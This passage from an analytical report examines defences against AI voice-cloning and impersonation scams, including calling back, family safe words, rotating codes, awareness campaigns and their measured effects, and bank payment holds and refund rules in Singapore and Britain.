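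Criminals can sometimes keep the line open after the victim thinks the call has ended. The victim then dials the right number but is still connected to the criminals. Friends Against Scams therefore recommends calling back from a different phone if possible. If the caller claimed to be from a bank or the police, it also suggests waiting a few minutes before calling back.

Eden, in *Your family should have a shared two-factor authentication code*, quotes a typical message in which a scammer posing as someone's child tells their mother that their phone is broken and asks her to save a new number. The claim of a broken phone discourages her from ringing the old number, but she should ring it anyway, since the real child's phone is probably working. Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau advises trying the old number or asking other relatives, according to *Fixed family code words and shared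 rotating codes* (2026).

A scammer can take over a relative's WhatsApp or Facebook account. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report*, based on a survey of 4,682 American adults, found that about three in ten had lost control of an online account at least once. For 14 per cent, a scammer had taken over and used a social media account. Replies and calls to a hijacked account reach the scammer, so the check has to go through a different service.

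The hardest problem with calling back is probably getting no answer. This proves very little, because the person could be in a meeting or could really have been kidnapped. WeLiveSecurity's *Safe word*, an article from the security company ESET, warns that scammers may monitor social media and strike while the person they are imitating is abroad and not checking for calls.

If the relative doesn't answer, CNN suggests sending a text message, calling another person's phone, or contacting someone who would know where the relative is. None of these has to be arranged in advance. If two people are present, one can check while the other keeps the caller talking, so neither has to hang up on a supposed kidnapper.

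Jennifer DeStefano's case shows that a check can succeed even when the voice is convincing. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* describes how she received a ransom demand and heard what seemed to be her 15-year-old daughter. The plot failed when she learned that her daughter was safe on a ski trip. But it is hard to think of checking during such a call. DeStefano later told a US Senate subcommittee that people almost never stop a loved one in despair to verify their identity.

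Survey evidence also suggests that checking helps. CommBank's *Why scams still succeed* (2026) found that 87 per cent of scam victims had made no independent check before they realised what was happening. Many thought a check was unnecessary or didn't know how to make one. People who had escaped a scam most often said they had noticed a red flag, remembered a warning or checked the request. The survey covered all types of scam and relied on people's memories, so it doesn't show how many victims would have avoided the scam by calling back.

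### Where the family safe word came from

Families used code words long before voice cloning. Allison Parshall, an editor at Scientific American, remembers having one in elementary school. If someone came to collect her and said her parents had sent them, she was supposed to ask for the word.

Kowatek's *Your AI clone could target your family, but there’s a simple defense*, a repost of an article from the technology site Ars Technica, traces the AI-era version of the safe word to Asara Near, an AI developer who proposed a "proof of humanity" word on Twitter on 27 March 2023. The name is slightly misleading, because the test only shows whether the caller knows the word. An AI that has obtained it passes, and a human impostor who doesn't know it fails.

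Large organisations soon took up the idea. In Britain, Starling Bank promoted it in *Safe Phrases* to support a government anti-fraud campaign. In *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), the FBI told American families to create a secret word or phrase. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, gave similar advice in Cosmos' *You need a safe word*, as did the National Cybersecurity Alliance in StaySafeOnline's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word*.

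Police in Shizuoka Prefecture, Japan, recommend a family code word against "ore-ore" fraud, in which a caller poses as a son or grandchild. That scam doesn't require AI, and a code word works just as well against a human impersonator. So the advice was already widespread by October 2026, whether or not INTERPOL gave it.

### Using a safe word, and how it fails

Relatives should agree on the safe word in person and avoid anything a stranger could look up, such as a pet's name, a birthday or a favourite sports team. When someone calls with an urgent request, the relative who answers should ask for the word and wait for the caller to say it. If the caller can't, the relative should hang up and call back. The family should change the word as soon as an outsider might know it.

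Organisations disagree about how to store a family safe word. Starling Bank says people who have to write it down should use paper and keep it off their devices, whereas the National Cybersecurity Alliance allows an encrypted password manager. Both are safer than sending it in a message, and Age UK's *AI scams* tells people never to share it by text or online. When a Scientific American editor suggested a secret question to her family, a relative immediately typed the answer into a group text, so they had to choose another.

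The most likely problem is that someone forgets the safe word, because a family may go years without needing it and then need it in an emergency. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies audio deepfakes and has a code word with his wife, recommends that family members ask each other for it now and then. The alliance suggests turning practice into a game. It also offers an online practice call from StaySafeOnline with an AI voice that may cry or yell, which is closer to the conditions in which people would need to remember the word.

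Scammers can also pretend to have forgotten the safe word. Eva Velasquez, who heads the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, told CBS News that a false grandchild might claim to be in jail and too distraught to remember it. The grandparent may then offer the word out of kindness. Velasquez knew of "a couple incidents" in which the victim had said the word first. Anyone who receives such a call should therefore refuse to give even a hint, however plausible the excuse sounds.

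A safe word also stops working once a scammer learns it. A trusted friend can give it away, and a stranger can overhear it. A gang could even call a mother and daughter at the same time, imitate the mother's voice to get the word from the daughter, and repeat it to the mother. This would take a lot of preparation for a family scam, but a safe word offers no protection against it.

A safe word also doesn't show whether a relative is speaking freely. A kidnapped daughter would know the word and could be forced to say it. The correct word would confirm that she was on the line, but not that she was safe or that paying would help, so the family would need the police.

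### What a right or wrong answer shows

A right answer should count for much more than a wrong one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 200 families each receive an urgent call from an apparent relative, and half of the calls are scams. Scammers give the right safe word 1 per cent of the time, and real relatives give it 80 per cent of the time.

| | Right word | Wrong word or none | Total |
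|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Real relatives | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All callers | 81 | 119 | 200 |

Only one of the 81 callers who give the right word is a scammer, so a right answer cuts the chance of a scam from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. Of the 119 who fail, 99 are scammers and 20 are real relatives who have forgotten the word, so a wrong answer raises the chance of a scam to only about 83 per cent.

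A right answer is stronger evidence than a wrong one because real relatives sometimes forget the word. A real relative is 80 times as likely as a scammer to give the right word, while a scammer is only about five times as likely as a real relative to get it wrong.

The results also depend on how common scams are among such calls. If only one call in ten were a scam, about 35 per cent of the callers who failed would be scammers and the rest would be genuine. If half the calls were scams, as before, but scammers could coax the word out of one victim in ten, the chance that a caller who gave the right word was a scammer would rise from 1 per cent to 11 per cent. Refusing to prompt the caller therefore matters at least as much as choosing an unusual word.

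Someone who gets a wrong answer should call back rather than ignore the caller. Jamie Rossato, CSIRO's chief information security officer, says he would never transfer money to his children unless they gave the safe word. He also recommends asking for it before anything seems suspicious. This is a good rule for protecting money because it doesn't depend on noticing anything odd. But with the invented numbers, 20 of the 100 real relatives would be refused, so a parent who follows the rule still has to find out whether the child is in trouble.

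### Personal questions, video calls and rotating codes

Families without a safe word can ask a personal question. Surrey's police and crime commissioner suggests asking for exact details of a shared memory, without prompting the caller. A good question can be very effective, because cloning a voice doesn't give a scammer the answer.

It is hard to choose a good question on the spot to test a caller. The name of a first school or a family dog may be on social media, where scammers also look for details that make their stories more believable. People give away other answers without realising it. In AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), about half of those surveyed said they took online quizzes or surveys or downloaded free apps on social media, which can expose this sort of information.

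Obscure personal questions are harder for scammers to research, but real relatives may not know the answers either. When the Scientific American editor's family swapped memories in search of a new secret, some of the memories stumped relatives. A safe word is generally better because everyone has agreed on it. If a family doesn't have one, a personal question is better than nothing and needs no preparation.

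Switching to video is less reliable. The National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests it because a scammer is less likely to have both a voice clone and a video deepfake ready, though it says to ask for the safe word even then. Switching may catch an unprepared caller, but the FBI warns that criminals use fake video in live chats, and the person on video is still whoever made the first call. Arshad reports that an Arup employee correctly suspected phishing, but familiar faces and voices on a video call overcame that suspicion. A caller's refusal to appear on video is a reason for suspicion, but a familiar face shouldn't be taken as proof of identity.

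Eden proposes replacing the safe word with a code that changes every 30 seconds. Each family member scans the same QR code into an authenticator app, which normally generates codes for signing in to websites. The QR code contains a secret key, and each phone combines this key with the current time to calculate the same six digits. The person who answers the call asks for the first three digits, and the caller then asks for the last three, so each can check the other.

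Nobody has to remember the code, and if someone overhears it, it soon becomes useless. With three digits, a scammer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing correctly. But anyone who steals an unlocked phone can read out the code, and a brother can pose as his sister if the whole family shares a key. As Eden puts it, "You have verified the code, but not the person." A real relative who calls from a police station or has broken their phone also can't look up the code, and scammers often tell those same stories. A safe word will be more practical for many families.

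### How many families have a safe word

CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026) reports a September 2025 survey of 1,988 Australians. It found that 74 per cent agreed they should set up a safe word with loved ones, but only 20 per cent had done so.

A March 2026 survey by Malwarebytes, a security software company, found that a similar or lower share of people had created a family code word. It covered 1,500 adults in the United States, Britain, Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The company's press release (Malwarebytes, 2026) gives the share as 13 per cent, but *Face Value* (Malwarebytes, 2026), its report on the same survey, gives 18 per cent. The company doesn't explain the difference.

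Even these figures probably overstate how many people could use a safe word. Some people may have forgotten the word they agreed on, and others may have one with their parents but not with their grandmother.

No published survey or experiment appears to measure how often a safe word has stopped a scam. The case for safe words rests on reasoning and on recommendations from organisations that cite no trial. Starling Bank says its customers haven't reported AI voice cloning as an issue, so its experience can't show how often safe words work. Few customers may have encountered voice cloning, or they may not have recognised it. Velasquez's incidents show that the method can fail, but not how often.

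Researchers could test family safe words fairly easily by staging scam calls to volunteers, as the *You Creep!* study did, and asking only half of the families to agree on a word beforehand. A test several months later would show how many people remembered both the word and to ask for it. Until someone does this, calling back has better evidence, because it exposed the fraud in real cases, though only a few.

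### Payments at work

Employers can make checking routine more easily than families can. A company can require two people to approve any large payment, and require staff to confirm every change to a supplier's bank details by ringing a number already on file. Because these rules apply to everybody, an employee doesn't need to suspect the finance director, or find the courage to challenge him, before checking.

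Two approvals help only if the second person checks independently. Scammers can deceive both approvers if they attend the same fake video conference. The second approver should contact the executive using details from the company directory, without relying on the first approver's account of the meeting. The rule must also apply to senior staff. In the US$36.3 million fraud in Singapore, the false chairman deceived the head of the firm. A subordinate who signs because the boss said so has not independently checked the request.

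Secrecy is a particular threat to this system. In the Singapore video call case, the non-disclosure agreement gave the finance director a respectable reason not to consult anyone. A company can prevent this by making clear that payments for confidential projects still need approval.

Confirming bank details protects against fraud in which criminals send a realistic invoice with a new account number, whether or not they use AI. CommBank advises calling the supplier on a verified number, since the one on the invoice may belong to the scammer. In its survey, only 55 per cent of small businesses had cross-checked supplier payment details in the previous six months. Some of the others may have had no new suppliers or changes to check, but the figure suggests that many businesses do not check routinely.

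The National Cybersecurity Alliance also recommends that colleagues agree on safe words different from those they use at home. This could work in a small team. In a large company, too many people would know the word, some of them would leave, and a criminal who had broken into the company's email might find it there. A large company can instead have staff call back on a number already on file, which doesn't depend on hundreds of employees keeping a secret.

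### When there is no real person to call

In INTERPOL's example of an online relationship, a victim who called back would only reach the scammer again. The scammer could also agree on a safe word and give it correctly whenever asked. A correct answer would show only that the victim was still talking to the same person or gang, but it might make the relationship feel more secure.

Video is no better as proof of who is calling. The FBI says that criminals make videos to "prove" to a victim that an online contact is real, and the Hong Kong ring used live face-swapping in much the same way. Waiting alone also does little to confirm a caller's identity.

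The usual advice, given by Friends Against Scams, the FBI and CommBank, is therefore not to send money to anyone before meeting them in person. People can follow this rule without establishing who the other person is. It will sometimes stop a genuine partner from getting help, but that seems an acceptable drawback, and a safe meeting in person can show whether the partner is genuine. Friends Against Scams also warns about relationships that move very fast, with a partner who can never quite meet and eventually asks for money.

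Someone in love may not apply the rule to their own relationship. A friend with no attachment to the partner may see the pattern more easily, which is why CommBank recommends talking to a friend and treats secrecy as a major risk factor. The friend can't verify the partner's identity either, but can ask why someone who has time for daily video calls never has time to meet.

If the partner proposes an investment, the victim can check the investment instead of the partner. Friends Against Scams tells people in Britain to look for the firm on the financial regulator's register and on its list of unauthorised firms. A new fake platform may not be on the list of unauthorised firms yet, so not finding it there means little. Its absence from the register is a much better reason to stop. The men targeted by the Hong Kong ring had no real woman to call, but they could have asked a regulator about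 the cryptocurrency platform they were steered towards.

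## Whether awareness campaigns reduce fraud

Calling back can expose an impostor only if people do it, and INTERPOL's last premise is that a campaign can get them to pause and check. Researchers have tested similar messages and lessons in several large experiments, though mostly against other kinds of fraud.

A video can save someone's money only if it reaches a person whom scammers will later target. That person has to understand the advice, remember it when the call comes and follow it under pressure. Following it also has to prevent a payment that they would otherwise have made. If half of the people got through each of the first four steps, only one in 16 would follow the advice. Researchers often measure success at an early step because that is easier, so a good result may show little about losses.

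### Reaching people and getting the message across

INTERPOL ran Think Twice mainly through social media and embedded a YouTube video in its release for the new campaign. People who follow police accounts or read fraud warnings may already be fairly careful, so high view counts wouldn't show that the videos had reached those most at risk.

Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* cites a Starling Bank survey in which nearly 46 per cent of British adults didn't know that voice-cloning scams existed. But some people who might seem vulnerable already know the advice. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) describes focus groups with 37 residents of an American independent living facility, aged 70 to 94. After discussing how deepfake impersonation scams work, the residents expressed broad familiarity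 with the threat, and many said they already contacted trusted relatives directly to check suspicious information. The group was small, and the discussion itself may have made the threat feel familiar.

The content of a warning also matters. *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (2026), a study led by Neil Kirk of Abertay University, reports two experiments with 150 people each. Listeners who read that AI can convincingly produce Scottish accents and dialects became less likely to label voices as human. A warning about the risks of AI deception had no measurable effect on its own. These results are encouraging for INTERPOL, whose release and videos focus on what the technology can do. However, according to Abertay University, the messages made listeners more cautious but didn't help them tell AI voices from human ones.

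Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) had better results with images in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They gave 1,200 Americans one of five short lessons: written tips, visual demonstrations of the usual flaws, a game, repeated practice with feedback, or an explanation of how AI makes deepfakes. The lessons improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points. However, that skill will become less useful as the telltale flaws disappear.

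Both research teams measured how people judged voices or images in an experiment. Neither measured whether they would ring a relative before sending money.

### How quickly people forget

In *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* (2022), Burke, Kieffer and colleagues tested a three-minute video, a format close to INTERPOL's. Their 2021 working paper describes the experiment. In May 2019 they randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to watch the video, read the same information as text, or receive no lesson. The lesson explained five techniques that investment fraudsters use, such as promising huge returns and creating urgency. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and a genuine one.

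Three months later, half of the people who had received a lesson were assigned a reminder with the same information in the other format. The table shows the average ratings.

| | No lesson | Video only | Text only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, straight afterwards | 5.4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | – |
| Genuine offer, straight afterwards | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.5 | – |
| Fraudulent offers, six months later | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

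A single lesson cut interest in the fraudulent offers by about 40 per cent, but almost none of that effect remained after six months. With a reminder, interest was still about 10 per cent lower than in the group without a lesson. Almost all of this benefit was among people with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy. In the bottom third for cognitive ability, people who had only read the text were more optimistic about the fraudulent offers six months later than those who had no lesson.

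INTERPOL's choice of video looks sensible, since Burke and colleagues found no such harm from the video they tested. But the effect of a campaign that people see once will probably fade. Think Twice had ended almost two years before the October launch, a very long gap for a reminder. However, "Wait. Validate" is much shorter than a list of five techniques and may be easier to remember.

### Following the advice outside the laboratory

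*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) measured how employees responded to simulated phishing emails at work. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation, sent ten of these emails to more than 19,500 employees, randomly assigned to one of four training groups or a control group. Employees who clicked on a link saw a lesson about phishing if they were in a training group, or an error page if they were in the control group.

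On average, the training groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Without training, under 2 per cent of employees fell for a message about an Outlook password, but 31 per cent for one about holiday policy. Employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual security training did no better than those who had done it long before.

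Lack of attention was part of the problem. Employees spent under ten seconds on more than half of the lessons and completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to fall for a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The 1.7-point figure also covers many employees who never clicked and so never saw a lesson, which makes it a better measure of the whole programme's value than of a completed lesson's.

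The best evidence for teaching people to pause and check comes from Uganda. Bird and Mazer (2026), in *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*, tested an audio game in a randomised trial with 27,162 users of mobile money, a service for saving and paying by phone. The game followed a couple who ran a small business and received scam calls. Players pressed keys under time pressure to choose how the couple should respond, then heard the consequences. The game taught them to "stop, check, act", which is very close to INTERPOL's slogan.

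Six to nine months later, the training had reduced the share of users who reported losing money to fraud in the previous six months from 7.1 to 5.7 per cent, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *What Uganda's IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention*. Bird and Mazer describe this as 20 per cent less money lost, but that figure appears to be the fall in the number of people who lost any. Users also reported their own losses, and those who had received fraud training may be more embarrassed to admit one. Still, this is a sizeable effect on the outcome that matters, and it lasted at least six months.

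Unlike viewers of a short video, players of the game spent an average of 18 minutes practising decisions. Bird and Mazer also sent text messages about fraud to people who hadn't played. These had no significant effect on their knowledge, attitudes and practices, but the same messages did prompt trained users to report more fraud. A video that shows a scam without asking the viewer to decide anything is probably more effective than the text messages and less effective than the game.

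### Preventing losses

*Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured responses to real scams. The researchers worked with the United States Postal Inspection Service and studied 2,253 people who had already fallen for mail fraud. Some received letters that addressed why victims respond to scams and encouraged recipients to resist and report them. Over the next four months, the share who responded to another mail scam was five percentage points lower in this group than in the group that received nothing.

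The organizers of that campaign knew whom to reach before it began. According to NAPSA (2025), an American association for adult protective services, it was meant for older adults who had recently lost money in mail scams, and postal inspectors could identify them. INTERPOL has no comparable way to identify parents before they receive a call in a cloned voice.

Australia's consumer regulator also wrote to likely victims. The Decision Lab's *Scam warning letters and risky financial transfers* reports that the letters reduced risky transfers by 75 per cent. But the summary compares differently worded letters and mentions no group that received no letter, so some recipients might have stopped sending money anyway.

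*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, the study most relevant to a mass campaign, is less encouraging. It examines a message that a major Danish bank sent to clients over 40. The researchers compared clients who were and weren't part of the campaign, using several statistical models that accounted for factors such as age, education and wealth. None of the models showed a significant effect on fraud. Few clients fall victim in any one period, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

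A small benefit could still justify a cheap video. If a million people watched it and it saved one in 10,000 of them from losing US$5,400, the amount Deborah Del Mastro's family lost in California, it would prevent US$540,000 in losses. Almost no study would be large enough to detect an effect that small.

### From emails and investment offers to a daughter's voice

Burke and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to invest if they had the money, so no participant could lose any, and those in the first survey had often just watched a lesson about fraud. Ho and colleagues' test was more realistic because the emails arrived during ordinary work, but an employee who ignores an email about holiday policy risks very little. A mother who is told that her daughter has been kidnapped may remember the advice to hang up and still not follow it, because hanging up on a real kidnapper could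 put her daughter in danger.

Some differences favour the campaign. People click on links in a second, often out of habit, but Del Mastro's caller needed more than five hours and several payments, which gives a victim in her position many chances to remember a warning. A call from a crying child is also unusual enough that it might remind the victim of the warning, whereas an email about a dress code would not.

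Earlier research on telephone fraud is mildly encouraging. Burke and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Susanne Scheibe and colleagues phoned past fraud victims to warn them about particular scams. Two to four weeks later, the victims were better at resisting telemarketing fraud, especially the scheme they had been warned about. This supports INTERPOL's decision to describe specific situations, such as a relative in trouble, as well as give general advice.

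If people were warned during the call, they wouldn't need to remember anything. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment that compares no warning, a single alert when the caller asks for financial information, and continuous predictions of what the scammer will say next. But participants watched a video of the call in a conference room, knowing that it might show a scam. Even a good result there wouldn't show that a frightened parent would obey an alert.

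The small *You Creep! It Really Worked!* study came closer to INTERPOL's example by using the cloned voices of participants' relatives and friends. It didn't test whether an awareness campaign would have protected participants.

### The payment stopped in Macao

Police outreach can also help someone who is already being deceived. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) describes a case from Operation First Light 2026, which ran from January to April in 97 countries and territories. Police holding an anti-fraud event in Macao discovered that scammers were manipulating one of the participants. The scammers had posed as public officials and persuaded the victim to transfer money for a supposed fraud investigation. Police intervened before the victim could send almost US$372,000.

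This case shows that outreach can prevent a large loss even when the victim hasn't recognised the scam, but not how often it does. INTERPOL chose the case as a highlight of a very large operation, and it doesn't say how many events police held or how many other participants were being deceived without anyone noticing.

The Macao case is also weak evidence for the October campaign. INTERPOL does not mention a deepfake in the case. More importantly, police officers were there to notice the problem and act on it, so the victim didn't have to remember a slogan and apply it alone. People watching a YouTube video don't have that help. The case better supports holding events in person, perhaps with INTERPOL's videos as part of the programme.

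### Doubt, denial and shame

Warnings can also do harm. In 2022, the political scientists John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes led them to disbelieve genuine political videos. Kirk's experiments point to a similar risk. If listeners call fewer voices human without getting better at telling human voices from fake ones, they will wrongly reject more real voices.

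Other researchers have found that this isn't inevitable. Geissler and colleagues' lessons improved people's judgment without reducing their trust in real images. In Burke and colleagues' experiment, the lessons slightly reduced interest in the genuine investment at first, but this effect was gone six months later. Trained users in Uganda used mobile money more and were more likely to say it felt safe. In *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) found that timely fraud education increased trust in digital financial services in a laboratory experiment in Nigeria.

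These results suggest that people need a way to settle their doubts, such as calling back. A father who remembers only that voices can be faked is more likely to hang up on a daughter who really has had an accident. Researchers should therefore measure how often people reject genuine calls and messages, as well as how often they trust fraudulent ones. *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use* (Barasa, 2026) registers a trial in Kenya that will measure both errors using text messages.

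Awareness of deepfakes also helps liars dismiss real recordings as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. A man who left a threatening voicemail could claim that somebody had cloned his voice, and people who had seen INTERPOL's videos might be more likely to believe him. But the campaign probably adds little to this problem, because the technology exists and the press constantly reports on it, so he could make the same claim anyway.

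Shame is a more direct concern for victims. *Fraud in Digital Finance*, by CGAP, an organisation that promotes access to financial services, reports that fraud victims in Kenya felt anxiety, anger and shame. Someone who has lost money might take "Don't take the bait" to mean that they were foolish, although the report doesn't show that warnings cause shame. If they then hide the loss, their bank has less chance of recovering the money. Yasuhira's remark that anyone can fall victim is useful here, and campaign videos could also tell people what to do after they have paid.

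### Should police make warnings with AI?

INTERPOL's AI-generated videos show viewers what the technology can do, and Kirk's results support this approach. The videos also carry a risk, because scammers make AI-generated videos of police too.

On 23 October, within a week of INTERPOL launching its campaign, the Singapore Police Force warned about Facebook advertisements that used AI-generated images of its officers to promote fake scam recovery services (*Police Advisory On Fake Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers*, 2026). Voltsichina's *Russian-backed Deepfake Urging to File for Money Reimbursement Claim under Interpol* describes at least four similar Facebook advertisements from February 2025, which impersonated INTERPOL and promised to return money to scam victims, typically with a link and an AI-generated video.

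People who have already lost money are the most likely to be confused, because they have good reason to be interested in a police video about scams and may badly want to believe that somebody can get their money back. If INTERPOL also publishes AI-generated videos, they can't treat every AI-generated video with its name on it as fake. They need a different rule, and INTERPOL already gives one on its website, where it says it never offers to recover money lost to fraud.

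The decision to use AI seems reasonable as long as each video has a clear label that stays on when others copy and repost it. The videos should also contain no requests to follow a link or enter details. A scammer could still copy a video and add a link, but could do the same with footage of a real police officer.

### How to measure the campaign's effect

When INTERPOL introduced the campaign, it described the threat and the videos but gave no target for how many people the videos should reach or how many losses they should prevent. It is unclear whether INTERPOL has set such targets internally or plans an evaluation. By early December the campaign was only seven weeks old, so it was too soon to expect good evidence on losses. Viewing figures could be available much sooner, but they would measure only how widely the videos were seen.

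National fraud figures can't establish whether campaigns reduce fraud either, partly because a successful campaign may increase the number of reports. In Uganda, the text messages raised the share of trained users who filed a fraud complaint by 0.36 percentage points, from a base of 0.7 per cent. A police force that saw such an increase might wrongly conclude that the campaign had failed.

A randomised trial would be much more informative. Banks in several countries could randomly divide their customers into three groups. One group would receive INTERPOL's videos, another a video that taught "Wait. Validate" without mentioning AI, and the third no video. Comparing the two video groups would show whether a campaign about deepfakes achieves more than ordinary advice about impersonation. The banks should assign whole households to the same group, since a mother who sees a video may tell her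 son about it.

The main outcome would be authorised payment fraud in the banks' records over the following year. If 1 per cent of customers normally lose money to impersonation scams each year and the videos reduce this to 0.9 per cent, the trial would need about 150,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the videos worked as well as the Ugandan game and reduced the share to 0.8 per cent, about 35,000 in each group would be enough. Assigning whole households would raise both numbers somewhat.

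Researchers could study the earlier steps with far fewer people by staging calls in relatives' cloned voices. About 400 people per group would be enough to detect a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in the share who agreed to pay. Some of the calls should come from the real relative, to test whether the videos had made people reject genuine requests. Participants would have to consent well in advance, and the story should be mild, such as a lost wallet, because a fake kidnapping would be cruel. The calls should take place about one month and six months after the videos, to measure how much of the advice people still follow.

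## What banks, phone networks, platforms and AI firms are asked to do

INTERPOL's campaign relies on whoever answers the call to stop the scam. The main objection to campaigns of this kind is that others are better placed to stop it. The objection has five premises:

1. The person on the phone is under pressure and often can't tell a cloned voice from a real one.
2. Almost every deepfake scam depends on firms, because the scammer needs software to clone the voice, a phone network or platform to reach the victim, and usually a bank to receive the money.
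3. Those firms see thousands of scams, employ specialists and have time to think.
4. They could prevent many losses at a cost lower than the losses themselves.
5. They do less than they could because victims bear much of the loss.

If all five are true, governments should move more of the burden onto firms. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Singapore’s Shared Responsibility Framework* makes a milder version of this argument, that the growth of phishing has shown the limits of expecting consumers to spot scams.

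The experiments on voice clones support the first premise. The third premise is weaker because no firm hears a private call. A bank sees only a customer who logs in as usual and pays a new account. In the Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), Gan Kim Yong, who chairs the authority, said that such payments are hard to tell from genuine ones, even with sophisticated systems. Many of the payments that banks flag turn out to be legitimate. The bank knows more about the receiving account than a frightened father does, but only he can call his daughter to check where she is.

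Measures that are weak on their own can also stop many scams when combined. If a phone network stopped a fifth of scam calls, victims' own checks stopped a fifth of the rest, and banks stopped a fifth of the payments that followed, about half of the scams would fail.

INTERPOL also has no power to regulate firms, so it can't order a bank to hold a payment. Governments do have that power, so those that relay the campaign without changing their own rules don't have the same defence.

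### Delaying payments

Scammers need victims to pay before checking whether the request is genuine. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI deepfakes are now convincing enough to trick people easily*, reports that more than half of British scam victims paid within 30 minutes. A bank that holds a payment for a day gives the victim time to check, and the bank doesn't have to recognise a deepfake to do this.

Singapore's major retail banks introduced a hold on large withdrawals on 15 October 2025. It covers accounts with at least S$50,000 (about US$39,000), according to the Association of Banks in Singapore. The bank holds a payment for 24 hours or rejects it if that payment and other withdrawals over the past 24 hours would total more than half of the balance. If a mother tries to send S$40,000 of her S$60,000 savings to free a son she wrongly believes has been kidnapped, she will probably hear from him before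 the money leaves her account.

The hold misses most scams, however. It applies only when at least S$25,000 leaves an account within a day, and 78 per cent of scam cases in the first half of 2026 involved losses of less than S$10,000, according to police figures. But the rule is aimed at people who could lose their life savings. Losses of S$100,000 or more made up under 5 per cent of cases but at least S$79 million of the S$411 million lost.

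There is little evidence yet of how much money the hold has saved. *Singapore Banks Roll Out New Safeguards* (finews.asia) reports that banks' measures prevented S$78 million in losses in the first seven months of 2025, but that was before the hold began.

The hold can delay honest customers' urgent payments, such as share purchases, although bill payments and standing instructions are exempt. Fintech News Singapore reported that one customer had complained about a hold on a transfer to their own account at another bank. The regulator has since reviewed the safeguard, but neither it nor the banks appear to have published how many legitimate payments the hold delays.

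Britain gives banks more discretion. Since October 2024 they have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This could catch smaller payments, but only those that look suspicious.

### Refunding victims in Britain

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers who lose money to authorised payment fraud. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, normally within five business days and up to £85,000 per claim. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who didn't take enough care, with exceptions for vulnerable people. Victims of voice-cloning scams don't have to prove that the voice was cloned.

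Having to refund victims gives banks a financial reason to prevent further scams. The receiving bank's share of the refund is particularly important because it gives that bank a reason to look for money mules' accounts, which scammers need however good their deepfakes are.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the reimbursement rule, reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88 per cent of reimbursable losses. That percentage excludes claims that banks judged to be outside the rule. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, measured refunds against all confirmed losses and found that the refunded share rose from 54 to 65 per cent. The share ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, partly because they record cases differently.

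Losses to this type of fraud were also about 21 per cent lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. Frontier Economics takes this as evidence that the rule worked, because the firms with the highest rates had the most to lose from refunds.

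The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. The rule applied to the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group, and firms with unusually high rates tend to move back towards the average anyway. Interviews provide some further support. One firm that hadn't signed the earlier voluntary refund code said the rule was the main reason it invested in new controls, including a way to hold risky payments.

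Crowdfund Insider's *UK APP Reimbursement Rules Help Return Funds to Victims* (2025) quotes critics who say "reimbursement is not prevention". One, from the fraud-detection company BioCatch, pointed to a 15 per cent rise in fraud between the first and second quarters of 2025. But losses peak every summer, so a rise in spring is weak evidence against the reimbursement rules.

Firms spend an estimated £44–56 million more a year on prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. Fraud that has moved elsewhere could cancel out that benefit. Losses on payments sent abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase, and if scams that victims have yet to report fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks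 the rule probably has a net benefit, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

There is little sign so far of the customer carelessness that some opponents of refunds expect. Firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims for lack of care, although they told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless. In January 2025 only 24 per cent of consumers knew the rule existed, so most people had no new reason to take risks. Carelessness could still increase as more people learn about refunds.

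The rule does not cover several situations in INTERPOL's campaign. It protects individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a company the size of Arup would not be covered. It also excludes payments abroad, such as Deborah Del Mastro's to Mexico, and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which romance scammers often ask for.

### Blocking forged caller numbers

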